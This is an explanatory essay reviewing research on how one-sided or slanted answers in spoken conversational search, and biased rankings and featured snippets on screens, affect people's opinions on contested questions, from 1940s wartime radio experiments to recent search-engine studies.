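# One-sided answers in spoken conversational search and their effect on opinions about contested questions

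## What spoken search is and how an answer can be one-sided

Spoken conversational search means asking a system questions by voice and hearing its answers, with no screen. For example, a person cooking dinner asks a smart speaker whether zoos should exist, and it answers only that zoos breed endangered animals that might otherwise die out. The person goes back to cooking having heard one argument for zoos and none against.

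Whether zoos should exist is a contested question because informed people disagree about it and both sides have serious arguments. In *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search*, Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues (2024) use it as their example of a question on which a spoken answer ought to give both sides. They are concerned that a system which gives one side more room, or puts it first, may shift the listener's opinion. Researchers have studied that possibility at length for on-screen results but much less for speech. Many people talk to such systems. Amazon (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of customers use the new version of its assistant Alexa and ask it to do more complex things, although the figure does not separate people who only listen from people who also look at a display.

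### Listening instead of scanning

A search engine's results page typically shows about ten links at once. The reader can scan the titles, skip some, and open two to compare them, and even a quick glance may turn up a result that argues for closing zoos. A spoken answer arrives one word at a time and leaves nothing on screen to look back at. According to *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani et al., 2022), this makes it hard for listeners to skim or to recall everything, and they may not know whether they have heard all the relevant information. A listener who hears only one side may therefore not notice that another is missing.

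Spoken answers also have to be short. Reading a results page aloud works badly, and in research that Zamani and colleagues review, people preferred longer summaries in text than in audio. González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* that listeners cannot dwell on a sentence or jump back to it as readers can. They cite research that puts the best length for listening material at 30 seconds to two minutes, and suggest that the limit for voice assistants may be much lower because people use them on the move and among distractions. In *Challenges in Supporting Exploratory Search through Voice Assistants*, Ma and Liu (2020) list walking, cycling, driving, cooking and eating among the typical occasions, and see a tension between answering quickly and letting people explore a topic. A quick answer is enough for someone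 who wants the boiling point of sugar syrup, but someone who asks about zoos misses something. These limits explain why a spoken answer tends to leave more out, though they don't prove that speech persuades people more than text.

A listener can ask a follow-up question to hear the other side. The cook could ask what critics of zoos say, but would have to think of asking. In *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*, Keverenge (2026) reported in November that Google was rolling out sources for web answers on supported smart displays, though users must be close enough to the screen to read them. Most people with a visual impairment understand speech better than sighted people do, according to Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024). But they and people who have difficulty reading also have the most reason to depend on spoken answers.

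### Stance, share and order

An answer's stance on a contested question is PRO if it supports the proposition and CON if it opposes it. The share of a stance is the proportion of answers that take it, which the research papers call "exposure". Order is the sequence in which the listener hears the answers. Share and order can vary separately, as four-answer lists show.

| Answers in the order heard | PRO share | Heard first | Heard last |
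|---|---|---|---|
| PRO PRO PRO CON | 75% | PRO | CON |
| PRO CON CON CON | 25% | PRO | CON |
| PRO PRO CON CON | 50% | PRO | CON |
| CON CON PRO PRO | 50% | CON | PRO |

A share effect is a change of attitude towards the stance that makes up most of what a person read or heard. An order effect is a change of attitude caused by which stance comes first or last, with the share held equal. The two are hard to separate in ordinary searches. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) describe a hypothetical results page on which eight documents favour zoos and two oppose them, with the favourable ones ranked higher. A reader who ends up favouring zoos may have been influenced by the majority, the ranking, or both.

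The short lists separate the effects of share and order. PRO PRO CON CON and CON CON PRO PRO have the same share but opposite orders, so if the people who heard them end up with different opinions, order is responsible. PRO PRO PRO CON and PRO CON CON CON both start with PRO and end with CON, so a difference in opinions there suggests an effect of share. Four places and two stances allow 16 arrangements: six with equal shares of PRO and CON, eight that split three to one, and two with a single stance throughout. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues designed an experiment around lists of this kind.

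Readers attend most to the top of a list on a screen, but it is unclear which position has the advantage in a spoken list. Zamani and colleagues report work suggesting that listeners may favour both the first and the last results they hear, but they treat the question as open. Remembering a result is also different from coming to believe it.

Share is a crude measure when there are few answers. With four answers, it moves in steps of 25 percentage points. With two, the list is either balanced or wholly one-sided. With one, as in the cook example, the share is 100% for whichever side the system picked, and order does not matter. Much of the one-sidedness in spoken search could therefore come from brevity alone, since a system that picked PRO and CON equally often across a thousand cooks would still give each of them only one side. Share also ignores length, so a long argument and a short one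 count as 50% each. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues deal with this by asking for summaries of under 30 words, so that four answers take less than a minute at an ordinary speaking pace.

Giving each side an equal share of the answer is a convenient benchmark, and a reasonable one for the question about zoos. It is less obviously right for whether cell phone radiation is safe, another question that both research groups use. That question depends largely on evidence, and if the evidence favors one side, an evenly split answer can also mislead.

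### Where one-sidedness can enter

Ji and colleagues write that bias can come from the data, the algorithms and the way a system presents its results. The documents a system draws on may contain many arguments for zoos and hardly any against. Even if the documents are balanced, ranking can favour one side, because only a few items can come first. Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues cite a Google search for "coffee health" whose results page failed to balance the benefits of coffee against its harms. A reader might still find the neglected side further down a page of ten links, but a smart speaker that reads out only the top result omits it.

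Summarising can also make an answer one-sided, in a way that is easier to overlook. Draws and colleagues illustrate a mildly favourable view with the sentence "Zoos are not great, but they benefit society." A program that has to keep its answer short could drop the first half, and the listener would hear an unreserved endorsement. Counting stances would not reveal the change, because both versions are labelled PRO.

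The person asking can also introduce the slant. Ji and colleagues contrast the question "Why is renewable energy inefficient?" with a request for its efficiencies. The first assumes that renewable energy is inefficient, and a system that answers it as worded will look for supporting reasons. Such questions may stem from confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, believe and remember what fits one's existing view. The bias can also affect how people respond to an answer. Ji and colleagues suggest that people may accept an answer they like without further questions and rephrase the query when they dislike what they hear. If so, a conversation could become one-sided even with a balanced system.

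Tone of voice can also make spoken results one-sided, and a page of links has no real equivalent. Two PRO and two CON answers of equal length are unbalanced if the voice sounds confident on one side and doubtful on the other. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which a confident or doubtful tone changed how believable listeners found the information. For that reason, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues plan to use one synthetic voice for all their answers, without added pauses or changes of pitch.

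### Measuring a change of mind

Most of the modern experiments measure opinion by having participants rate a proposition, such as "zoos should exist", on a 7-point scale before and after they read or hear the material. Attitude change is the second rating minus the first. Draws and colleagues use a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), with 0 as neutral, so a person who goes from "somewhat disagree" (−1) to "somewhat agree" (+1) has changed by +2. The largest possible change is 6 points in either direction.

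Averaging these numbers can hide changes of opinion. If one participant moves by +1 and another by −1, the average change is zero, although both have changed their minds. Draws and colleagues showed half their participants rankings that favoured the supporting side and half rankings that favoured the opposing side, so signed changes could have cancelled out. They therefore analysed the size of each change and ignored its direction. This suited their purpose, but it doesn't show whether a person moved towards the favoured stance or away from it. A rating may also change simply because the participant was asked the same question twice, so the important comparison is between groups who received different rankings.

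Ratings matter more in studies of spoken search because researchers have few other measures. Researchers who study search on screens can record clicks, eye movements and time spent on each page, but Ji and colleagues observe that spoken search has no established equivalent. They also note that even reading time is ambiguous, since a person may spend longer on an opposing view to find fault with it.

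Many of these studies choose people with mild views, meaning those who pick one of the three middle points on the scale. Draws and colleagues cite earlier research in which such people changed their attitudes more readily than people with strong opinions. Also, the scale cannot record a more favourable opinion from someone who starts at +3. To find suitable questions, Draws and colleagues asked 100 people about 18 topics from ProCon, a website that lists controversial issues, having already left out highly politicised topics such as abortion and gun control. They kept a topic if the average opinion did not lean clearly to one side and more than half of the respondents held mild views. Five topics met both criteria: social networking sites, zoos, cell phone radiation, bottled water and whether obesity is a disease.

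This procedure makes an effect easier to detect but harder to generalise, because it keeps topics such as bottled water and removes the ones on which people worry about the public being swayed. Opinions on the removed topics also seem to move less. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of 7-point scale with search pages and AI-generated podcasts, and found larger changes on moderately controversial topics than on highly controversial ones. Some researchers do recruit people with strong views. The experiment in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) included only people at the two ends of the scale on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms, and gave some of them results slanted against their own view.

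### Three feared harms and the evidence each needs

Ji and colleagues warn that a biased system can polarise societies, reinforce stereotypes and influence public opinion on critical matters. They do not test for these harms, so later sections compare the warning with the evidence. Their paper is mainly a proposal for how to study bias in spoken search. Its only new data come from seven people who listened to search results of about a minute each while sensors recorded their brain activity and skin conductance. The researchers compared a topic the listeners found easy with one they found hard. They did not vary the stance of the answers, and they state that they had not set out to manipulate bias.

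The warning may still be right, but it combines three different things, and evidence for one can even count against another. Polarisation, for example, means that people with different views move further apart, and opinions can shift without it. Suppose four listeners rate a proposition at −1, −1, +1 and +1, so that the average is 0 and the two camps are 2 points apart. If all four hear a PRO-heavy answer and each moves up by one point, the ratings become 0, 0, +2 and +2. The average rises to 1, but the camps are still 2 points apart. If the ratings instead become −2, −2, +2 and +2, the listeners have polarised, because the gap has doubled to 4 even though the average is still 0.

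A shift in public opinion requires the same slant to reach many people and move them, on average, in the same direction. If an assistant's slant varied at random from one listener to the next, individual opinions might change a good deal while the average hardly moved. An experiment can show that slanted answers shift its participants' opinions. Researchers need other evidence to show that a real assistant consistently favors one side, that many people ask it contested questions, and that the change in opinion outlasts the session.

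Polarisation requires something that moves different people in different directions. A system might give sceptics and enthusiasts different answers because they word their questions differently. Or both might hear the same balanced answer and each keep the half they like. A uniform slant can instead narrow the gap, if a PRO-heavy answer wins over opponents and leaves supporters where they were. To detect polarisation, a researcher has to include people from both camps and track each camp separately, which is difficult in a study that has recruited only people with mild views. Evidence that people seek out information they agree with is not enough to show polarisation. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) studied that habit in conversational search in *Generative Echo Chamber?* and acknowledge that their study does not fully capture how the way people consume information affects polarisation.

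Effects on stereotypes have to be measured differently. A person's rating of zoos or bottled water doesn't show what they believe about women, migrants, or people with a particular accent. A researcher would have to measure beliefs about the group before and after people hear the answers, and compare listeners who heard different content or different voices. Zamani and colleagues consider it plausible that a system's tone or persona reinforces existing biases about people who speak in particular ways. An even split between PRO and CON content would not prevent that.

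## Radio talks and courtroom recordings: early experiments on hearing one side or both

Psychologists tested one-sided and two-sided arguments on listeners decades before voice assistants existed. Three experiments from the 1940s and 1950s are most relevant here. In two of them, some listeners heard the case for one conclusion and others heard the same case with a few opposing points added. In the third, everyone heard both sides in full, and the researchers varied which side came first and how long people waited.

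### A long war with Japan

Early in 1945 the US Army worried that its soldiers expected the war to end soon, and wanted them to understand how much fighting remained. The people who made its educational programmes disagreed about whether to mention the reasons for optimism. Mentioning them might raise doubts, but leaving them out might irritate men who already had those reasons in mind. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists doing research for the War Department, tested both approaches. Schramm (1954) reprinted their account in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

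The experiment used two recordings in the style of a radio talk, in which a commentator analysed the Pacific war and concluded that it would last at least two years after Germany's defeat. The one-sided version ran for 15 minutes and covered the distances involved, Japan's stockpiles, the determination of its people, and the fact that the Americans had not yet fought most of its army. The two-sided version added four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority and Japan's shipping losses. If PRO means the view that the war would be long, the PRO share of the running time was 100% in the one-sided version and about 79% in the two-sided version, which was still far from an even split.

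The soldiers did not know they were in an experiment. In the first week of April they filled in what looked like a general War Department survey, which included a question about how long the Pacific war would last. The following week, at their regular orientation meetings, 214 of them heard the one-sided recording, 214 heard the two-sided recording and 197 heard neither. All of them then filled in a second form, supposedly to give their opinion of the programme or the meetings.

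Hovland and his colleagues counted a man as having changed his mind if his estimate moved by at least half a year. They took the percentage who moved to a longer estimate and subtracted the percentage who moved to a shorter one. Then they subtracted the same figure for the men who had heard no recording, because a week of war news could change opinions too. The results below are these net percentages.

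| Listeners | One-sided talk | Two-sided talk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected a short war | 36% | 48% |
| Expected a long war | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

Overall, the two talks did about equally well. But the two-sided talk worked better on men who disagreed with the commentator and on those with more schooling, while the one-sided talk worked better on men who already agreed and on those with less schooling.

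Most of the one-sided talk's advantage came from one small group, although textbooks usually repeat the result as described above. Among men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war, the one-sided talk had a net effect of 64% and the two-sided talk −3%. In the other three combinations of schooling and initial view, the two-sided talk did better, by 7 to 15 percentage points. Judging by the proportions in the sample, probably only about 30 men in the first group heard each recording. Hovland and his colleagues put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at less than one in 100, though it was also the most striking of several comparisons. They suggest that these men may never have considered the arguments for optimism before the commentator presented them.

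The researchers tracked men on both sides of the question, so the figures have some bearing on polarisation. The one-sided talk moved both groups towards a longer estimate, but it moved more of the men who already held that view, so it may have widened the gap between the groups. The two-sided talk moved more of the opponents, which would tend to narrow the gap. The percentages measure how many men changed their estimates, not by how much, so they can't establish either effect.

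Neither recording mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could take no position on it. Less than a week before the soldiers heard the talks, the Soviet government announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. When asked on the second form what important facts were missing, 23% of those who had heard the two-sided talk wrote in Soviet help, compared with 13% of those who had heard the one-sided talk. The two-sided talk also lost some credibility because of the omission. Among men who expected a short war and counted on a great deal of Soviet help, 37% said it did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided talk. Among men who expected a short war but did not count on such help, the two-sided talk did slightly better, 61% to 56%.

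Hovland and his colleagues concluded that a speaker who appears to cover both sides raises the audience's expectations and loses more by leaving out an argument the audience knows. Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, reports later work consistent with this. Leaving out well-known opposing facts weakened an appeal, but so did including unfamiliar ones. A voice assistant that offers two reasons for zoos and two against might therefore lose the trust of a listener who knows a better argument. A listener who is new to the subject, and presumably more likely to ask, would not notice that the argument was missing.

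Both versions also persuaded men of something false, since Japan surrendered about three months after Germany. The four extra minutes of opposing facts in one version did not prevent this. The experiment doesn't show that speech is especially persuasive either, because Hovland and his colleagues gave nobody the same material in print. They chose recordings mainly because it was simple to prepare them in two versions.

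### What happens when the other side turns up

The soldiers gave their estimates immediately after listening. Lumsdaine and another psychologist, Irving Janis, wanted to know whether such changes in opinion would last once listeners heard the opposing case. Severin and Tankard (1979), in *Communications Theories*, describe Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment, published in 1953. Listeners heard a recorded radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not produce large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. The one-sided version stressed that the country lacked the necessary secrets, effective espionage and industry. The two-sided version briefly added that it had uranium mines in Siberia, many top scientists and growing industry.

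A week later, half of each group heard a second programme, where a different speaker argued that the Soviet Union had probably developed the bomb already. This speaker elaborated on the opposing points from the two-sided version and added new ones. The researchers asked everyone how long it would take the Soviet Union to produce bombs in large numbers, first several weeks before the first programme and again at the end. The table gives the net percentage who moved towards the first speaker's view.

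| First programme | Heard no opposing programme | Heard the opposing programme a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% |

Without the second programme, the two versions were about equally effective, as they had been with the soldiers. With it, the one-sided version lost almost all of its effect, while the two-sided version kept most of its effect. The gap of 59 percentage points is very large for this field, though its precision is hard to judge because Severin and Tankard give no sample size.

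Lumsdaine and Janis compared the effect to inoculation. A listener who has already heard the main objections, and heard a speaker maintain the conclusion despite them, has some reason to discount those objections the next time. Cohen reports another explanation, which came from the psychologist Leon Festinger. The two-sided programme drew attention to the controversy, so listeners may have discussed it during the week and settled their views in conversation. In that case the resistance came from talking to other people, which someone alone with a smart speaker might not do.

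A person who hears only that zoos breed endangered animals might likewise favour zoos until a friend describes the enclosures. Someone is likely to raise the other side of a question that people often argue about, but on an obscure one, perhaps whether a town should build a new reservoir, the listener may not hear the other side for months and would resemble the 64% group.

An effect can also fade without any opposing speaker. In *One-Sided vs. Two-Sided Messages*, Hilyard (1966) gave people statements for and against revising abortion laws and varied the mixture, so the experiment matches the idea of share unusually closely. Among neutral people, those who received 17 PRO statements changed their attitudes more at first than those who received 34 statements, half PRO and half CON. By a later test, only the first group had lost a significant part of its change. There were only 16 people in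 each condition, and the messages differed in length as well as share. Hilyard found no significant fading after any of the 34-statement messages, including one that was entirely PRO, so repetition may have helped to fix the attitude. People who already had a view showed similar patterns, but too weakly to be statistically significant.

### Mentioning an objection and answering it

The two-sided talks in these experiments included opposing points, but the speakers did not argue at length against each one. Answering objections turned out to matter a great deal. In the 1960s, William McGuire developed the inoculation idea using beliefs that hardly anyone had heard challenged, such as that one should brush one's teeth after every meal. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978) reviews the results. In one experiment, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, agreement averaged 12.62 on a 15-point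 scale and fell to 6.64 after people read an attack on the belief. People who had received more arguments for the belief two days earlier ended only slightly higher, at 7.39. Those who had first seen weakened objections along with answers to them ended at 10.22.

When no attack followed, the purely supportive material strengthened the belief most, raising agreement to 14.34, which McGuire called the "paper tiger" effect. In a second experiment, with a week's delay, seeing objections answered protected people's beliefs even when the attack used different objections. Agreement fell to 5.73 among people without this preparation, but only to 8.70 among those with it. The prepared people also rated the attacking arguments as less credible, so part of the protection seems to come from a general doubt about objections.

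However, McGuire's participants read their material, and he chose beliefs that people had never needed to defend. Most people who ask about zoos, by contrast, have heard at least one complaint about them.

*Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* (Allen, 1991), which pooled the results of many experiments, found that a two-sided message persuades more than a one-sided message if it refutes the opposing case, and less if it only mentions that case. The pooled evidence did not fit the prediction, suggested by the soldiers' results, that the better choice depends on the audience's initial view. This is another reason to be careful with the first two rows of the soldiers' table.

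Daniel O'Keefe repeated the analysis on a larger scale in 1999, with 107 studies and 20,111 participants according to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*. He separated advertising from other topics, which are closer to contested questions. On those topics, people found two-sided messages that refuted the opposing arguments more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages. Messages that mentioned the other side without answering it were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible.

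These average differences are small. Across 1,149 studies of 30 such choices in message design, including whether to present one side or both, the typical effect is a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 1% of the variation in how far people are persuaded. For any new message, the option that does better on average may well do worse. The drop from 64% to 2% is therefore a poor guide to how large an effect to expect from a voice assistant.

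In all this research a message succeeds if it moves people towards the speaker's conclusion, whereas someone designing a fair spoken answer wants listeners to make up their own minds. Four short answers, two PRO and two CON, resemble a two-sided message without refutation, and the finding that such messages persuade less suits that aim. An answer such as "Critics say zoos are cruel, but modern zoos give their animals far more space" is more worrying. It sounds balanced because it names both sides, but it also refutes one of them, which is the form that the meta-analyses found most persuasive. Someone counting the stances might still record it as an even split.

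### The first word and the last

Even a balanced answer has to present one side first. In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Lund had students read or hear both sides of an issue from their instructor, found that the first side had the advantage, and proposed a law of primacy. Cohen describes how that law failed when Hovland and Wallace Mandell repeated the work and most of their groups favoured the last side, an effect psychologists call recency. Listeners who wrote down their opinion for publication after hearing the first side tended to stick to it, while those who wrote it anonymously remained open to the second. So when researchers ask participants to rate a proposition privately before and after an answer, the first rating probably doesn't fix people's opinions.

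Norman Miller and Donald Campbell suspected that timing could explain the contradictory results. Their 1959 experiment used the transcript of a lawsuit over a defective vaporiser. As LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* recounts, they edited it into two blocks, one with all the plaintiff's material and one with all the defendant's. Some participants got the plaintiff's side first and others the defendant's. The second side followed either immediately or a week later. They then gave their judgement either immediately or after another week.

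Miller and Campbell reasoned that persuasion should behave much like memory. According to the encyclopedia article *Primacy/Recency Effects*, they expected the first of two back-to-back messages to interfere with the second, giving the first side a small lead. Forgetting favours the second side, because people heard it more recently. But people forget quickly at first and slowly afterwards, so this advantage depends on how long the delays are.

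As an invented example, suppose the first side's argument starts with a force of 110 and the second side's with 100. An argument loses 10 points while the other side is speaking, 60 within a week and 70 within two weeks.

| Gap between sides | Wait before judging | Force of first side | Force of second side | What Miller and Campbell found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100 | 100 | Little difference |
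| None | One week | 50 | 40 | First side won |
| One week | None | 50 | 100 | Last side won |
| One week | One week | 40 | 40 | Little difference |

In the second row, both arguments are about a week old and have faded equally, so only the first side's advantage remains. In the third row, the first argument has had a week to fade and the second is fresh.

Miller and Campbell's account requires people's opinions to follow what they remember, and often they don't. Hilyard tested participants' recall of the abortion statements and found no correlation between how much they remembered and how far their attitudes had changed. People may form an impression while listening and keep it after forgetting the arguments. That could still produce primacy, but for a different reason.

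### From the courtroom to the smart speaker

Someone who hears four short answers in a minute and gives an opinion straight away matches the first row of the table, where Miller and Campbell found little effect of order. Most experiments on spoken search are likely to use that schedule because it fits into one session. Even if they find no order effect, one could appear later. After a week, the same listeners should have moved towards the side they heard first, and researchers could test this simply by asking them again. The side heard last should have the most influence when days separate the two, for instance if a person asks about zoos one week, hears the opposing case the next and votes on a local zoo that afternoon.

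The prediction for share is that a wholly one-sided answer will change people's opinions at once but lose much of its effect if they later come across a good opposing argument. If so, a study that measures opinion only at the end of the session would overstate the lasting harm and miss the possibility that a slanted answer with a token objection has a longer-lasting effect.

The early listeners differ from voice assistant users in ways that could make the effects larger or smaller. The soldiers were attending an Army orientation hour, and the commentator told them what to conclude. Trial participants knew that each side wanted to win. A person who asks a smart speaker about zoos may take the reply as plain information and be less on guard. Another wartime study, described in Schramm's volume, suggests this may matter. Soldiers who thought an Army film was propaganda changed their opinions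 less than those who thought it was meant to inform. But the suspicious soldiers may have been harder to persuade in general.

None of these listeners had asked a question, either. Someone who asks has a reason to listen, can ask again, and may already have worded the question to suit one side. The arguments were also much longer. The Army's commentator had fifteen minutes to build a case from geography, stockpiles and troop numbers, whereas a summary of under 30 words has room for only one reason, which the listener may have heard before.

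## Ranked results on a screen: does order or share change minds?

The soldiers in 1945 heard whatever the Army played them, but a person looking at a page of search results chooses what to read. The order of the results influences that choice, so people who see one side first also tend to read more of it. The best-known experiments on search and opinion do not separate the effect of seeing one side first from the effect of reading more of it.

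### The search engine manipulation effect

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published those experiments in 2015, and Epstein (2023) later submitted the paper to the US Senate Judiciary Committee with his testimony. They built a mock search engine called Kadoodle with 30 real search results and the linked web pages, all about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in Australia's 2010 election. They chose a foreign election so that their American participants would be undecided.

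The results filled five pages, with six results on each. One group got the web pages most favourable to Gillard first, neutral ones in the middle and those most favourable to Abbott last. A second group got the reverse order, and a control group got an order that favoured neither. Everyone read short biographies of the candidates, said how they would vote, searched for up to 15 minutes and then answered the same questions again.

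In the first experiment, 68 people saw a slanted ranking. Before searching, 31 of them chose the candidate it favoured, and afterwards 46 did. Epstein and Robertson call the percentage increase in that candidate's votes, here 48.4%, vote manipulation power (VMP).

| Participants | Election | Average familiarity with the candidates (1–10) | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of 102 in San Diego | Australia, 2010 | 1.4 | 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7% |
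| 2,100 across the United States | Australia, 2010 | 1.9 | 37.1% |
| 2,150 in India | India, 2014, during the voting | 7.7 to 8.5 | 10.6% |

Epstein and Robertson conclude that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, which they call the search engine manipulation effect. The four experiments on the Australian election support that figure. The Indian experiment, the only one with real voters in a live campaign, produced about half that effect. Excluding 56 people who responded in the opposite direction raises the Indian result to 19.8%, but excluding people for that reason is bound to enlarge the effect.

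Indian voters already knew a lot about their candidates, which probably explains much of the difference. Even in the American national sample, the increase was 19.3% among people who said they were familiar with the Australian candidates and 38.7% among those who were not.

All five experiments measured opinion straight after one search. Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may be short-lived, but they expect repeated searches to strengthen it. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, reports that shifts grow as people see more content with the same slant. But a real campaign also exposes voters to the other side, and in Lumsdaine and Janis's radio experiment, such exposure removed nearly all the effect of a one-sided programme.

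### Two ways for order to work

Everyone in these experiments could open all 30 web pages, but people spent most of their time on the first page of results. All six results on that page favoured the same candidate, or five of the six in versions where the researchers swapped one result to disguise the slant. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, another 2025 paper from Epstein's group, also found that most clicks were on the first page. A participant whose ranking favoured Gillard therefore read mostly pro-Gillard material, and either the order of the results or the share that favoured her could explain a shift towards her. Draws and colleagues point out that other early experiments on the effect had the same problem.

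In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018) repeated the finding, with a shift of 39.0%, and attributed it largely to order effects. In one sense this must be right, because only order differed between the groups in the original experiments. But order can change which pages people open, and so the share of each side that they read, or it can make the same pages more persuasive in one sequence than in another. Only the second is an order effect with the share held equal. The distinction matters little to someone worried about search engines, since a slanted ranking shifts opinion either way, but it is crucial for speech, because a person who listens to all four answers hears the same share of each side whichever comes first.

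In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) applied the method to issues, using data from March 2016 on 1,137 Americans without strong beliefs about the topic they were given. The number choosing the favoured view rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% on fracking, and 17.8% on whether people are born gay or choose to be. The shift was smallest on the topic whose arguments participants knew best, which fits the Indian result. The rankings again ran from results favouring one side to results favouring the other, so this replication doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of share either.

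The control group for fracking saw alternating results and still moved 0.73 points against fracking on an 11-point scale. The group that saw anti-fracking pages first moved 1.76 points, so about 40% of its change may have come simply from reading about fracking.

### The same ten results in different orders

Draws and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of order by showing each participant ten results on one of the five topics described earlier, five supporting the proposition and five opposing it. Pages with "little" ranking bias mixed the two sides together, pages with "extreme" bias put all five results for one side above all five for the other, and pages with "moderate" bias fell in between. The five topics and three levels of bias made 15 groups. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data.

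The researchers recruited 391 people, nearly all of whom had mild views on at least one topic, and analysed data from 364. They asked participants to imagine that the government wanted their informed opinion, and required them to spend at least two minutes on the results so that they would look beyond the top few. Participants opened an average of 2.3 web pages.

Afterwards, 70% of participants had moved at least one point on the 7-point scale, and the average change, ignoring direction, was 1.06 points. The size of the change did not differ significantly between the three levels of ranking bias (p = 0.19). A non-significant result can mean too little data, so the researchers also calculated a Bayes factor. The data were 8.56 times as probable if ranking bias made no difference as they were if it did, which counts as moderate evidence for no effect.

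This null result is weaker than it sounds, because the main test ignored the direction of change. It could not have detected a ranking that turned a shift of −1 into one of +1. The preregistered plan had specified signed changes, and the researchers could have kept them by comparing the two directions within each level of bias, as they did in a later, unplanned analysis. Participants were also spread unevenly across topics, with 209 of the 364 reading about obesity and only nine about zoos.

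The results of the unplanned analysis look different. The first figure in each table cell is for rankings that favoured the supporting side, and the second is for rankings that favoured the opposing side.

| Ranking bias | Supporting share of the pages people opened | Average attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 53% / 49% | +0.13 / +0.11 |
| Moderate | 66% / 44% | +0.21 / +0.04 |
| Extreme | 74% / 32% | +0.50 / −0.17 |

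With extreme bias, the two groups' average changes differed by 0.67 points, in the direction of the ranking (p = 0.01). This looks like a small search engine manipulation effect on a balanced page, although the groups had also read different things, because people opened the top results most often.

Two further analyses suggest that share explains more than order. The larger the proportion of supporting pages people opened, the more they moved towards support. The correlation was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in attitude change. Among the 77 people who had viewed equal numbers of supporting and opposing pages, the side the ranking favoured made no detectable difference (p = 0.85).

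Neither finding proves that share is the cause. The correlation is unlikely to be chance, but participants chose what to open. Someone who was warming to zoos halfway through the search may have opened more pro-zoo pages because their mind was already changing. The researchers can't rule this out, because they did not record the order of clicks or ask for opinions during the search. They did find that people's initial views did not affect which side they opened, although everyone in the sample held a mild view. The 77 people who read both sides equally also chose to do so, and they may be people whom order doesn't sway. The results make share the more likely explanation, but a proper test would require researchers to decide what each person reads.

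### A single highlighted answer

Search engines often display a featured snippet, a passage quoted in a box above the other results as a direct answer to the question. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) tested whether a featured snippet could shift opinions on obesity, school uniforms and intellectual property. They gave 182 people with mild or neutral views a page of ten results that alternated between the two sides. For each topic, the same four passages always filled the top four places, but the one that came first, in the box, varied by group.

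People who saw a supporting featured snippet moved 0.55 points towards support on average, and those who saw an opposing one moved 0.28 points against. This gap of 0.83 points is larger than the one between the most slanted rankings in the experiment by Draws and colleagues, even though Bink and colleagues highlighted only one result and the list was balanced. The snippet's position at the top is probably not the whole reason, because the rankings with little bias in the Draws experiment also put one side first, then mixed the two, and produced a gap of only 0.02 points. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and Bink and colleagues had no group that saw a page without a featured snippet.

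Participants also adopted some of the snippet's reasoning. They wrote down their reasons before and after the search, and one of the researchers sorted these into seven kinds, such as moral, economic or functional (for example, that school uniforms improve grades). Of the 99 people who gave usable reasons and had not already used the snippet's kind of reasoning, 32 (32%) used it afterwards, compared with the 14% expected if people picked among the seven kinds at random. This comparison probably exaggerates the snippet's influence, because some reasons come to mind more easily than others. Someone thinking about intellectual property is likely to mention money whatever snippet they see. A fairer benchmark would be how often people gave the same kind of reason after seeing a different snippet on the same topic.

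Some participants named other articles that had impressed them, and one doubted that the snippet came from a reputable source. Of the people with a mild view who saw a snippet arguing against it, only 14% changed their view to match the snippet, so the average shift came from a minority.

This is the closest that research on screens comes to a single spoken reply. Only 17.6% of participants opened any result, and about half of their clicks went to the page the snippet came from. Most participants saw only the highlighted answer and whatever they noticed in the titles and short extracts below it. Those extracts showed opposing views, which a smart speaker that gives one answer does not do. The snippet might have more influence without them.

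Search engines now also write their own summaries. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested these on health topics, including raw milk. For each topic, the researchers wrote four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral. They found that the summaries influenced people's attitudes. The snippet result therefore seems to extend to the kind of composed answer that current voice assistants give, at least for health questions on a screen.

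### Who changes their mind

Nearly all these participants had mild opinions or none. In *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024) recruited 255 people with views of any strength and asked them to find arguments for a mock debate about abortion or obesity. The slanted pages had six results for one side at the top, then two neutral results and two for the other side.

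People with strong views changed by an average of 0.08 points, compared with 0.65 for moderate views and 0.79 for weak ones. The study was exploratory, and the researchers set no threshold of statistical significance. They also chose abortion because people tend to feel strongly about it, so the difference may partly reflect the topic.

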